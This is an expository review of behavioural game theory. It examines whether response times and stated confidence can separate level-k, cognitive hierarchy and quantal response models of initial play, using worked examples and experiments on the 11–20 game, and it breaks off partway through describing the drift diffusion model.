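# Response times and stated confidence as tests of models of strategic play

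## Why choice frequencies may not separate models of strategic play

Behavioural game theory studies how people choose when the outcome also depends on other people's choices. Its data come mostly from experiments in which participants see a game, pick an action, and earn money according to what they and an anonymous partner picked. Researchers judge models of strategic thinking by how closely they reproduce the choice frequencies in each game (say, 73% chose A and 27% chose B). However, models with quite different accounts of how players decide can predict the same frequencies. Some experimenters therefore also record how long each player takes and ask how sure the player is of the choice. They hope that a model that predicts choices correctly but is wrong about how players make them will also make wrong predictions about response times or confidence.

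Most of this work concerns initial play, meaning the choices people make in a game they are playing for the first time, without feedback. With no experience of the game, a player has to reason it through, guess, or do something in between. The models below differ on which of these players do.

### One game, worked by hand

In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) use a game small enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose A or B at the same time, without talking. The first number in each cell is the payoff in dollars to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

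| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row picks B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players pick the same letter, they get nothing. If they pick different letters, the player who picked A gets 2 and the player who picked B gets 1. The game is symmetric.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the other will do. If a player believes the other will choose A with probability q, choosing A earns 2(1 − q) on average and choosing B earns q, so A's expected advantage is Δ = 2 − 3q. A is the best response when q is below two thirds, and B is the best response when q is above it.

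In a Nash equilibrium, every player best-responds to what the others actually do. This game has three such equilibria. In two of them, one player takes A and the other takes B, but strangers have no way to settle who gets the better role. In the third, each plays A with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between A and B. Nash equilibrium has a poor record of predicting initial play. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published datasets and found that in 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to actions that some participants took.

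The level-k model drops the requirement that players' beliefs be correct. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, which in abstract games like this one usually means picking at random. A level-1 player believes the other player is level-0, so q = 1/2, A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, and the level-1 player picks A. A level-2 player believes the other player is level-1 and will certainly pick A, so A earns 0, B earns 1, and the level-2 player picks B. A level-3 player picks A again, and the choice continues to alternate at higher levels.

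The only change in Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 cognitive hierarchy model is that each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of treating everyone else as exactly one level down. This can reverse the predicted choice. A level-2 player who thinks 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1 expects A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and picks B, as before. If the player instead thinks 80% are level-0 and 20% are level-1, they expect A with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and pick A.

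People also slip, and they slip more readily when a mistake costs little. Quantal response builds this in: players choose better options more often, but not always. For two options the usual (logit) formula for the probability of choosing A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)),

where the precision parameter λ sets how sharply the player reacts to the gap. A level-1 player faces Δ = 0.5. With λ = 0 this player picks A half the time, with λ = 1 the figure is 62.2%, with λ = 2 it is 73.1%, and with λ = 10 it is 99.3%. A level-2 player with λ = 2 who expects level-1 players to choose A 73.1% of the time faces Δ = −0.19 and picks A about 40% of the time, where an error-free level-2 player never would. Stahl and Wilson combined steps and errors in roughly this way in 1994, and the result goes by the name of quantal level-k.

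In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of 1995, players still make errors but their beliefs are correct. Everyone responds noisily to the choice frequencies that everyone's noisy responses produce. With λ = 2, a frequency of 73.1% cannot be an equilibrium, because if the others choose A that often, B is the better choice. The only equilibrium is near 60%, where Δ = 0.2, λΔ = 0.4, and the formula returns about 60%. A larger λ raises the equilibrium towards the Nash value of 67% but never past it.

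### What one frequency reveals

Solving the formula for λΔ gives λΔ = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a frequency of 73.1% implies that λΔ = 1. The experimenter knows the dollar payoffs, but Δ also depends on the player's beliefs and on how much the player values the money, and neither can be inferred from a single frequency. In the game above, λΔ = 1 fits a player with λ = 2 who expects the other player to choose A half the time and so sees a gap of 50 cents. It also fits a less exact player with λ = 1 who expects A a third of the time and sees a gap of a dollar, and a much more exact player with λ = 5 who expects A 60% of the time and sees a gap of 20 cents. All three choose A equally often, even though the decision is easy for one and close for another.

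(λ also carries a unit. Payoffs in cents make every Δ a hundred times larger and the matching λ a hundred times smaller, so Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all ten datasets to expected cents before comparing anything.)

All this assumes that everybody responds in the same way. If they don't, there is another possible explanation for the 73.1%. Suppose that 46.2% of participants see that A is better and always choose it, while the other 53.8% toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers choose A, so A's total share is 46.2 + 26.9 = 73.1%. In level-k terms, the first group are level-1 players who never make errors, and the second are level-0 players. If each person plays once, no statistical test of their choices can distinguish this population from one in which everybody is equally noisy with λΔ = 1, however many people take part. But members of the two populations might well differ in how sure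 they say they are.

A third population, with 73.1% level-1 players and 26.9% level-2 players, would produce the same choice frequencies. Goeree and García-Pola use this construction to show that a level-k model with freely chosen shares can fit every possible frequency in the game. They also show that if the levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which one parameter fixes all the shares, A's frequency must lie between 1/2 and 5/8, so an observed 73.1% would refute the model.

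Having people play the same game twice would in principle help separate the models. With common noise, 53.4% should choose A both times, compared with 59.7% under the mixture of experts and coin-tossers. But the second round is no longer initial play, and a person who remembers the first choice may repeat it.

This ambiguity appears in real data. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted a level-k model in which level-1 and level-2 players sometimes err at random. They estimated the share of level-0 players at 18%, with a 95% credible interval from 1% to 42%. The interval was wide because random errors and random players produce the same pattern of choices. Under quantal level-k, where the probability of an error depends on the payoff gap, the estimate was 32% and the interval narrowed to 29–35%. The data were the same, so the added precision came from the assumption about errors. In the quantal model,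 level-2 players also seemed to believe that level-1 players were far less precise (λ = 0.05) than they were (λ = 0.16). Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the low figure may approximate a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, which would be another case of the 73.1% puzzle.

### Errors made to measure

The logit formula is itself an assumption. In its general form, QRE adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action, and the player takes the action with the highest total. The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and all come from one particular bell-like distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007; in print 2008) examines what the theory still rules out when the analyst relaxes some of these assumptions about the errors.

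Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can fit any choice frequencies in a single finite game, as long as every action has a positive share and the analyst can choose the distribution of the payoff errors. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be either independent across actions or identically distributed, as long as they don't have to be both.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses a one-person example to show how payoff errors can be chosen to fit observed choices. Option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. Option 2 has no error, while option 1 has an error of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Option 1 therefore appears to pay 3 nine times in ten, and the player picks the worse option 90% of the time. Different numbers can produce any other percentage. The same method works for games. A modeler can fix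 all players' choice frequencies at their observed values, compute the expected payoffs these imply, and choose errors for each player that reproduce that player's frequencies. The observed frequencies are then an equilibrium because they are reproduced for all players at once.

Haile and colleagues were questioning the evidence for QRE, not claiming to refute it. A good fit in one game, no matter how many people play it, supports the theory only to the extent that the extra assumptions about errors rule out some choice frequencies. Assuming independent logit errors rules out many frequencies in some games with three or more actions, where the possible frequencies lie on a curve, but it may rule out little in a symmetric two-by-two game. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) proves the same result for a newer model related to QRE, and shows that limiting the permitted beliefs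 restores falsifiable predictions.

Goeree and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, replied that nobody should want such errors. They proposed to call a QRE regular if every action has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. These conditions don't require a particular formula, but they can still rule out most choice frequencies in a game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When Goeree and colleagues raised one player's prize for one of the two matches from 1 to 9, only 16.7% of all possible pairs of frequencies were compatible with any regular QRE.

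For the two-by-two game above, Goeree and García-Pola put the range of regular QRE between 1/2 and 2/3 when both players behave alike. A frequency of 73.1% would therefore count against that entire family but would be consistent with a noisy level-1 player. Choices can separate the two models here because QRE requires correct beliefs and level-1 does not. A frequency of 60% would not separate them.

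A sceptic is most likely to challenge the last of the four conditions. If the error on a poor option varies much more than the errors on the others, players can choose that option more often than a better one. This could happen because some options may be harder to evaluate than others. Goeree and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

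### What more games can settle

These restrictions rule out much more when they are applied across games. In the example of the noisy crowd and the mixed crowd, suppose the payoff for choosing A against B rises from 2 to 4. A player who expects the opponent to toss a coin now sees a gap of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 between the expected payoffs of A and B. If everyone is noisy with λ = 2, then λΔ = 3 and 95.3% choose A. If 46.2% always take the better option and the rest toss coins, 73.1% choose A, as before. With a payoff of 1.2 instead of 4, the share choosing A falls to 55.0% in the noisy crowd and is still 73.1% in the mixed crowd. A handful of such games would be enough to tell the two crowds apart, provided that λ and the shares of the types stay the same from game to game.

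Haile and colleagues call the corresponding condition on errors invariance, meaning that the distribution of errors does not change when the payoffs do. Under invariance, if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, that action cannot be chosen less often, a prediction that data can contradict. But invariance may not hold, because people may take more care or make larger errors when the stakes rise. Haile and colleagues observe that most studies estimate a separate λ for each treatment, and that attempts to use a single error distribution have often been unsuccessful. A researcher who lets λ vary from game to game loses the test that the extra games were supposed to provide.

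A rejection of QRE is therefore hard to interpret. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) describes its own cross-game test as a joint test of QRE, risk neutrality, an unchanging error distribution and a single equilibrium in the data. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, measured how much such added assumptions matter. Their participants played a series of matching pennies games with varying payoffs. They estimated the value people put on money and the shape of their errors instead of assuming either, but still assumed that the error distribution stayed the same across games. The test rejected QRE for 70% of participants under the conventional assumptions and for 30% under the flexible ones, so more than half of the apparent failures came from the auxiliary assumptions. The logit shape did badly, partly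 because participants chose the option at the top of the screen too often. The flexible test can still detect departures from QRE, since in simulations it rejected QRE almost every time when level-k players had generated the data.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models directly, using only choices: 13,863 of them from 142 games. They fitted each model on some of the games and scored it on the others. This mattered because the ranking on the fitted games matched the ranking on the held-out games only 45% of the time. QRE and noisy introspection (Goeree and Holt's 2004 model, in which each deeper step of reasoning about the other player is noisier) predicted significantly better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy in five datasets. In five others, including the pooled one, the order was reversed. Quantal level-k, which includes both errors and steps of reasoning, was the best existing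 model overall. After trying 29 variants, they recommended a simpler two-parameter hybrid, a quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels. Its best-supported values were λ = 0.20 and an average of 1.12 steps, which makes a third of the population level-0.

Comparisons across a large set of games show that Nash equilibrium predicts choices less well than rival models, and that both payoff-sensitive errors and limited steps of reasoning improve forecasts. They leave open whether either ingredient describes a process in the player. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that the steps do. They are unsure about the errors, which may be part of human reasoning or may just approximate behaviour better than uniform mistakes do.

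Choice frequencies may fail to separate the models partly because the model families overlap in theory. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, derive the cognitive hierarchy model as a special case of a QRE in which players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others. The models can also fit the data almost equally well. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares models on games in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A hybrid of quantal response and cognitive hierarchy fits best across all the treatments, but where players had to write down a full plan in advance, its likelihood was nearly identical to that of QRE. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, found on three-by-three games that most of the gain in prediction came from a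 richer description of level-0 players, and that the choice of strategic model mattered less. Zhu and colleagues found near-equal fits even with thousands of games.

A game designed to challenge one particular model can be more informative than many ordinary games, but it also has limits. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 dollars and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 dollars for asking for exactly one dollar less than the other player. If level-0 players ask for 20, level-1 players ask for 19 and level-2 players for 18, and most participants do stop after one to three steps. In 2018, Goeree, Louis and Zhang arranged the amounts in a row of boxes, running from 19 on the far left down to 11 and then 20 on the far right, and gave the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. The reasoning is the same, but reaching 19 now takes nine steps.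 Participants still clustered on 19 and 20, which the standard level-k model cannot explain. Goeree, Louis and Zhang explained this result by noisy introspection.

Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with 72 students and got the same pattern of choices. They also paired the students and had each write a message to persuade their partner, which revealed their reasoning. Judging by the messages, 31 students were level-0. Only 12 of those proposed 20, the amount the standard model assumes all level-0 players choose, and the more strategic students' expectations about level-0 play also differed from that assumption. Unusual level-0 behaviour is therefore a second explanation for the crowding at 19 and 20. Choices in the new game had ruled out one version of level-k but did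 not show what should replace it. Interpreting messages involves judgement, and the second explanation adds to the first more than it refutes it.

Beliefs can also provide evidence that choices do not. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, describe two people who both always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one because she expects others to choose at random and the other because she expects them to defect. The first has the beliefs of a level-1 player and the second those of a level-2 player, but their choices alone cannot distinguish them. Goeree and García-Pola asked participants in 13 games what they expected others to do. The answers contradicted the belief assumptions of both QRE and level-k in every game, including games where one of the models could match the choices.

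### Two further measures

Research on individual decisions has run into the same difficulty. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show that choosing x over y more than half the time does not prove a preference for x without an assumption about the noise, and that response times can replace that assumption. The choice models described above do not include response times or confidence. To predict either from one of these models, a researcher has to add a linking assumption, which connects the model's account of choice to the new measure.

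Response time, which some authors call deliberation time, is the time from the display of a game to the player's choice. It might help separate models because a player may need longer to take more steps of reasoning, or to tell apart two options that are close together, even when the final choices look the same.

Stated confidence is a player's report, usually from 0 to 100%, of how sure they are that their choice was the best one. It might help separate the models because a player who tossed a coin and a player who saw a clear best response can choose the same action but report very different confidence.

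## Response time as a count of reasoning steps

In the level-k model, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Each step presumably takes time, so response times might provide a check that choices cannot. A researcher who observes a level-2 choice usually concludes that the player took two steps, but the choice is the only evidence for those steps. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, call this argument essentially circular, because a player who merely liked the look of an option could have made the same choice. They therefore add the assumption that a player's total response time is the sum of the times of the successive steps. If choices that supposedly need more steps do not take longer, then either this assumption or the count of steps is wrong.

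### When a player stops thinking

The assumption yields predictions only with a rule for how many steps a player takes. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier use the rule in Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014). A player starts from an anchor, the action they would choose without any strategic thought. In the first step the player realises that the other may play their own anchor, and finds the best response to it. In the second step the player realises that the other may have got this far too, and responds to that, and so on. Step k has a cognitive cost c(k), which reflects the player's ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs. The player stops after k steps if

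v(k + 1) < c(k + 1),

that is, when the next step would cost more than it is worth. Alaoui and Penta do not suppose that people consciously make this calculation, only that they behave as if they did.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier define the value of a step as the most a player could gain by taking it. In the 11–20 game, a player about to ask for 20 would gain most from thinking further if the other player also asks for 20. Asking for 19 would then win the bonus of 20 and bring 39 in total instead of 20, so the first step is worth 19. Each later step is also worth 19, and with a bonus of 40 every step is worth 39.

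If a step of value v takes τ(v) seconds, a player who takes K steps needs

T = τ₁(v(1)) + τ₂(v(2)) + … + τ_K(v(K)).

The model predicts that players take at least as many steps when the value of every step rises, and that within a single game, choices that need more steps take longer. If the time for a step does not depend on its value, higher incentives should lengthen the total time or leave it unchanged, because they can only add steps. If more valuable steps are faster, a choice that needs a given number of steps should take less time when incentives are higher. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier expected more valuable steps to be faster, since people generally choose more slowly between options of nearly equal value.

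If larger incentives make each step faster, they can either increase or decrease total time. Suppose that a step of value v takes 100/v seconds, and that the first four steps cost a player 10, 18, 30 and 45 points. When each step is worth 19 points, the player takes two steps in 10.5 seconds. When each is worth 39, the player takes three steps in 7.7 seconds, so the larger incentive produces more reasoning in less time. If the costs instead rise more slowly, as 10, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 45, the player still takes two steps when each is worth 19, but takes five steps in 12.8 seconds when each is worth 39. Because the model allows total time to rise or fall, a researcher who wants to test it has to look at the time taken for a given number of steps.

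### Seconds per level

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier tested the predictions on 128 students at the University of Cologne. Each student played a series of 11–20 games and then one beauty contest, without learning any results until the end.

In a beauty contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a set fraction of the average wins a prize. In Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's experiment, the fraction was two thirds, and the 32 students in each session competed for 500 points, worth €12.50. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best answer is 33, which is the level-1 choice. Level 2 responds to 33 with 22, and level 3 responds to 22 with 15. The researchers assigned each student to the nearest level and found 38 near 33, 12 near 22, 11 near 15 and 7 at higher levels, with most of the rest at level 0.

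Level-0 choices took about 18 seconds, and each level above that added 5.0 seconds. The increase was still 4.5 seconds per level after adjusting for cognitive ability, gender, attitude to strategic uncertainty and how quickly students answered simple questions about themselves. Level accounted for about 15% of the variation in times. But each student played this game only once, so the comparison is between different people, and some who tend to choose low numbers may be slower for reasons other than the extra steps.

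The 11–20 games allowed a comparison of each student with themselves. The students played Goeree, Louis and Zhang's version with a row of ten boxes, and the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's was 20 or 40 points. The rightmost box always contained 20, the highest amount, which makes it the natural choice for someone who ignores the other player. Each step of reasoning then moves the choice one box to the left, whatever the other boxes contain. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier could therefore change the amounts without changing the steps. These were three of their variants, with the results for response time:

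| | BASE | FLAT | EXTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts from left to right, small differences | 11, 12, … 19, 20 | nine boxes of 17, then 20 | 19, 18, … 11, then 20 |
| Amounts from left to right, large differences | 2, 4, … 18, 20 | nine boxes of 14, then 20 | 18, 16, … 2, then 20 |
| Average response time | 9.9 s | 9.9 s | 12.6 s |
| Extra time per level | +0.66 s | +0.62 s | −0.11 s (not significant) |
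| Effect of the larger bonus on time | −2.4 s | +1.9 s | −0.1 s (not significant) |

In BASE and FLAT, most students chose one of the boxes for levels 0 to 3, and higher levels took longer, as predicted. But each extra level added 0.66 or 0.62 seconds, compared with 5.0 seconds in the beauty contest. One reason may be that the next step in the 11–20 game is only a move to the neighbouring box, while in the beauty contest it means calculating two thirds of a number. The students also got faster with practice, by about a second with each further game in the series, which is more than a level added. A step therefore has no standard duration. Researchers cannot work out how many steps a player took from response time alone, but they can compare players of the same game.

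### The effect of a larger bonus

Raising the bonus from 20 to 40 points led to slightly more steps, as the stopping rule predicts. The average level rose from 1.51 to 1.71 in BASE and from 1.46 to 1.58 in FLAT. Response times fell by 2.4 seconds in BASE and rose by 1.9 seconds in FLAT. The fall in BASE contradicts the idea that a step takes the same time whatever it is worth, because more steps would then have taken longer.

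Faster steps could explain the fall. In BASE, each level added 1.19 seconds with the small bonus and only 0.19 seconds with the large one. This difference was marginally significant (p = 0.058), but in a within-student comparison it shrank to 0.65 seconds and was no longer significant. Results from FLAT also support the explanation. Lowering the nine equal amounts from 17 to 14 reduces the value of only the first step. The average level fell from 1.77 to 1.28, as expected, but times rose by 1.9 seconds, which is consistent with less valuable steps taking longer.

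The effect of the bonus in FLAT is harder to explain. Among choices of the same level, the larger bonus still added 1.7 seconds. According to the model, the time for a given level should fall if more valuable steps are faster and otherwise stay the same. The bonus may have led students to think further than their choices reveal. Alaoui and Penta's model allows this, because what players do depends on their beliefs about the other player as well as on how far they have reasoned. Someone who has taken three steps in the 11–20 game understands enough to ask for 17, but will ask for 18 if they expect the other player to ask for 19.

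*Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2026) reanalyses the same data, and its results make the support from BASE look weaker. It looks separately at eight versions of the game, made up of four variants (the fourth is described below), each with small and with large differences between the amounts. The larger bonus shortened times in two versions, lengthened them in five and made no difference in one. In BASE, times fell in the version with small differences and rose in the one with large differences. Yet the larger bonus raised the value of a step by 20 points in both, from 19 to 39 in one and from 18 to 38 in the other, so the model does not obviously explain the opposite effects. The order of the games may partly explain them. The students played the games in one of only four sequences, and Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves report adjusting for participants'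 characteristics but not for order.

### Choices that look like nine steps

EXTR is the arrangement in which Goeree, Louis and Zhang found so many players choosing 19, nine steps from the anchor. In Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's experiment, 38% to 62% of the students chose the rightmost box, depending on the version, and 25% to 33% chose one of the two leftmost boxes. Students almost never chose those two boxes in BASE or FLAT. If these choices reflect level-k reasoning, at least a quarter of the students took eight or nine steps in EXTR.

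Response times in EXTR show no sign of rising with level. At the rate found in BASE, a level-9 choice would take about five seconds longer than a level-1 choice. In EXTR, the estimate was a fall of 0.11 seconds per level, and its margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 0.3 seconds per level, so the data rule out an increase as large as the one in BASE. The larger bonus also made no significant difference to the average level, which was 3.12 with the small bonus and 3.30 with the large one.

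The same students played BASE, FLAT and EXTR, and the path of reasoning was the same in all three, so if steps took time in BASE and FLAT, they should have taken time in EXTR. Most of the students who chose the leftmost boxes therefore probably had not taken eight or nine steps. They had thought about the game, since choices in EXTR took almost three seconds longer on average than in BASE, but they did not use the extra time to take more steps. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier suggest that some used a simple rule, such as picking the largest amount that still offers a chance of the bonus. In the version with small differences, that amount is 19, in the leftmost box.

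### How secure is the inference?

The argument about EXTR depends on response time rising with level in BASE and FLAT, and the evidence for this has two weaknesses. One is that level-0 choices in BASE were slow. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier estimated the time for level-0 choices separately, in case students picked the rightmost box on sight and so created a false trend. Instead, level-0 choices in BASE took 2.3 seconds longer than the trend at higher levels implied, which made them slower than choices at levels 1, 2 and 3. If each step simply added time, they would be the fastest. Level-0 choices were not significantly faster or slower than the trend in FLAT, and they were clearly fast only in EXTR, by 3.5 seconds.

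Some students who chose 20 in BASE had probably thought about the other player and then preferred a certain 20 points to a gamble on the bonus. Their choice counts as no steps, although they may have taken several. The same problem can arise at any level, so the level inferred from a choice is at best a minimum for the number of steps. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, tested whether players had stopped at the limit of their understanding. They gave students a tutorial on the strategic structure of the 11–20 game and then had them play against people who had not received it. A student who had been holding back because of low expectations of others would have no reason to change their choice, so one who moved to a higher level must have learned something useful. Many students turned out to have been at their limit when they faced opponents they regarded as more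 sophisticated, but beliefs about others also influenced choices.

Gill and Rosokha inferred people's levels of reasoning from their stated beliefs as well as their choices, and found that those with greater cognitive ability and more experience reasoned at higher levels.

The other weakness is that there is little evidence that time increases with level for about half of the students, those who did badly on the cognitive reflection test. The test is a set of problems that tempt people into an intuitive but wrong answer. In the beauty contest, a level added 1.4 seconds among the low scorers, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 5.7 seconds among the high scorers. In BASE, it added 0.11 seconds among the low scorers and 1.36 among the high scorers. In FLAT, the two groups did not differ significantly. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier suggest that some low scorers chose at random. A random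 number in the beauty contest will sometimes land near 22 or 15, and the researcher will count it as level-2 or level-3 reasoning.

*Thinking fast, thinking badly* (Jimenez Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues, 2018) gives this explanation some outside support. It found that people give wrong answers on the test faster than right ones, so low scorers may tend not to stop and think. However, the low scorers were not significantly quicker in the beauty contest. They seem to have spent about as long on it as the others, without their choices reflecting that time.

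The split by test score strengthens the case against the level-k reading of EXTR. In BASE, response time rose most clearly with level among high scorers, by 1.36 seconds per level. In EXTR, their times rose by only 0.07 seconds per level.

Random guessing is unlikely to explain the leftmost choices, because guesses would have fallen on boxes 1 and 2 just as often, and students rarely chose those. A cleverer player might notice that the best reply is always one box further left and jump to the end without working through the steps. That would still be a kind of strategic reasoning, and the mistake would be in the additive assumption rather than in the player's assigned level. But a larger bonus should have encouraged such players, and it had no significant effect.

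Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also considered whether some students were being generous and wanted to leave the other player a chance of the bonus. Generosity poorly explains choosing the leftmost box, since nobody can win a bonus by choosing a box to the left of it. They still tested the idea with the fourth variant, SOCP, in which the two rightmost boxes both contained 20. A student who took the outer one gave up any chance of a bonus but left the other player one. Of the 128 students, 36 did this at least once, but they scored no higher than the rest on a separate measure of concern for others.

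The remaining possible explanation is noise. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018), in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, fitted four models to choices in the ordinary game and used them to predict choices and beliefs in five variants. The models in which players make errors and everyone knows it predicted best. These models do not include response times, so the flat times in EXTR neither support nor contradict them and are evidence only against the claim that the students took eight or nine steps.

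### Does thinking about an opponent take time?

Before measuring how long each reasoning step takes, researchers can test whether people take extra time to think about the other player at all. This requires two similar tasks that differ in how much the other player matters. Brañas-Garza, Meloso and Miller (2013), in *Interactive and Statistical Reasoning*, used a pair of bargaining games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the Yes-or-No Game, the responder must accept or reject without knowing the offer. The offer cannot influence the answer, so a proposer who cares only about money can offer the minimum of 10 without guessing what the responder will do.

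In the experiment, 378 students in Jena each played one of the games once. Proposers saw the same screen and had the same options in the Ultimatum Game and the Yes-or-No Game, yet they took an average of 30.9 seconds in the first and 25.3 seconds in the second.

It is less clear that proposers spent the extra time on successive steps of reasoning. Under a cognitive hierarchy model, proposers who reason further become more confident that the responder will accept anything, so the slowest should offer close to 10. The fastest tenth offered 47.8 points on average and the slowest tenth 38.4, but most of the fall came right after the fastest group, and nobody in the slowest group offered 10. Instead, offers became more varied as response times lengthened. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no support for step-by-step reasoning and proposed that people use the time to recall similar situations and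 what others accepted in them. Given what responders were willing to accept, an offer of 40 would have earned the most, and moderately slow proposers chose it more often than any other offer. However, the differences in expected earnings between faster and slower proposers were weak, and not significant when the groups were of equal size.

The test also assumes that deeper reasoning leads to an offer of 10, which is true only if proposers think responders care about nothing but money. A proposer who expects the responder to refuse an unfair offer may well reason carefully and settle on 40. So the result is evidence only against step-by-step reasoning about a purely selfish opponent.

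Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018), in *Does response time predict withdrawal decisions?*, studied a similar contrast in a simulated bank run. Three depositors, one of them a computer that always withdraws, decide in turn whether to take their money out. If both human depositors leave their money in, each receives 140 points. If only one does, that person receives 60 and the other person receives 100. In some positions, such as last in line, leaving the money in is better whatever the other person does. Sometimes the depositor knows the other person's decision, and sometimes they see only a withdrawal that either the person or the computer could have made.

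In the experiment, 60 students played 15 rounds. When leaving the money in was always the better choice, they took 21.3 seconds if they were uncertain what the other person had done and 17.0 seconds if they knew. They appear to have spent about four seconds thinking about the other person's choice, even though it could not change what they should do. They took 18.8 seconds when one choice was always better and 19.7 seconds when none was, which is not a clear difference. Kiss and colleagues suggest that finding such a choice may be as hard as forming a belief about the other person.

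The experiment also illustrates that a slow choice is not always well reasoned. When students knew that the other person had left the money in, withdrawing could only lose them money. The three students who withdrew anyway took 37.7 seconds on average, against 16.3 for those who left it in. Three students are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but confusion is the obvious explanation for their mistake. The students also learned the outcome after each round, so most of these choices were not initial play.

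### One choice at high stakes

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided practice effects by having each participant make only one paid choice. They recruited 834 people online in 2020 and another 880 in 2026, and gave each person one of two games with four actions. The payoffs were percentage chances of winning a prize, which was $22 for some participants and $2.50 for others. Those who didn't win the prize got $2. The simpler game has a level-1 action, a level-2 action and two dominated actions, for which another action earns more whatever the opponent does. The harder game has actions for levels 1, 2 and 3, and one dominated action.

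Higher stakes can affect a player directly, or because the player expects the opponent to react to them. The experiment separated these effects using Alaoui and Penta's replacement method. A participant with a $22 prize might face a choice made by someone in a pair where both prizes were $2.50. That person was playing against somebody else, so they had no reason to react to the participant's higher stakes.

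Participants took roughly 40–45% longer to respond in both games when their own prize was higher. With low-stakes opponents, the average rose from 66 to 82 seconds in the simpler game and from 55 to 94 seconds in the harder one. These times include stating beliefs about the opponent, which participants did on the same screen. A higher prize for the opponent did not change response times in the simpler game but lengthened them by almost 20% in the harder one. Since participants' own stakes stayed the same, they probably spent the extra time working out what a better-motivated opponent would do.

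Raising the participant's own prize also changed choices. In the simpler game, it increased the share of level-2 choices by 20 percentage points. In the harder game, it made level-2 choices more common and dominated ones rarer, but the share of level-3 choices stayed near 15%. Slower participants in both games were also more likely to choose the level-2 action and less likely to choose a dominated one. The share of level-3 choices hardly changed with response time, although level-3 reasoning should take the longest.

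The imputed level seems wrong here too, but guessing could produce the same pattern. In the harder game, 6–12% of participants chose the dominated action, which no belief about the opponent can justify. If these were guesses, and guesses fall evenly on the four actions, then another 6–12% chose the level-3 action by guessing, which would be between two fifths and three quarters of everyone who chose it. Dominated choices became rarer as response times lengthened, so guesses presumably did too. For the level-3 share to stay the same, the number of people choosing that action by reasoning would have to rise with time, as the additive assumption predicts.

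## Response time as a sign of how close the options are

Research on individual decisions finds that people take longer to choose when the options seem almost equally good to them. A slow player may therefore have faced a harder comparison than a fast one, rather than reasoned through more steps, and may be more likely to make a mistake.

The idea that people take longer to choose between closely matched options comes from evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until there is enough to decide. These models predict both the choice and how long it takes, so they don't require a separate assumption about how long a step of reasoning lasts. However, they require assumptions about where the evidence comes from and when a person stops gathering it, and both are harder to justify in games.

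### The drift diffusion model

The best-known evidence accumulation model is the drift diffusion model. Suppose a person has to choose between A and B, and A is better for them. They keep a running balance of the evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. On average the balance drifts upwards at a rate v, but noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the balance reaches the upper threshold, +a, first, and B if it reaches the lower threshold, −a, first. The drift v is larger when the options differ more in value, or when the person is better at telling them apart. The threshold a measures caution, because a person with a higher threshold needs more evidence before choosing.

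Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, give formulas for the error rate and the average time. When the balance starts at zero, the probability of choosing the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)),

and the mean decision time is

(a/v) tanh(av/s²),

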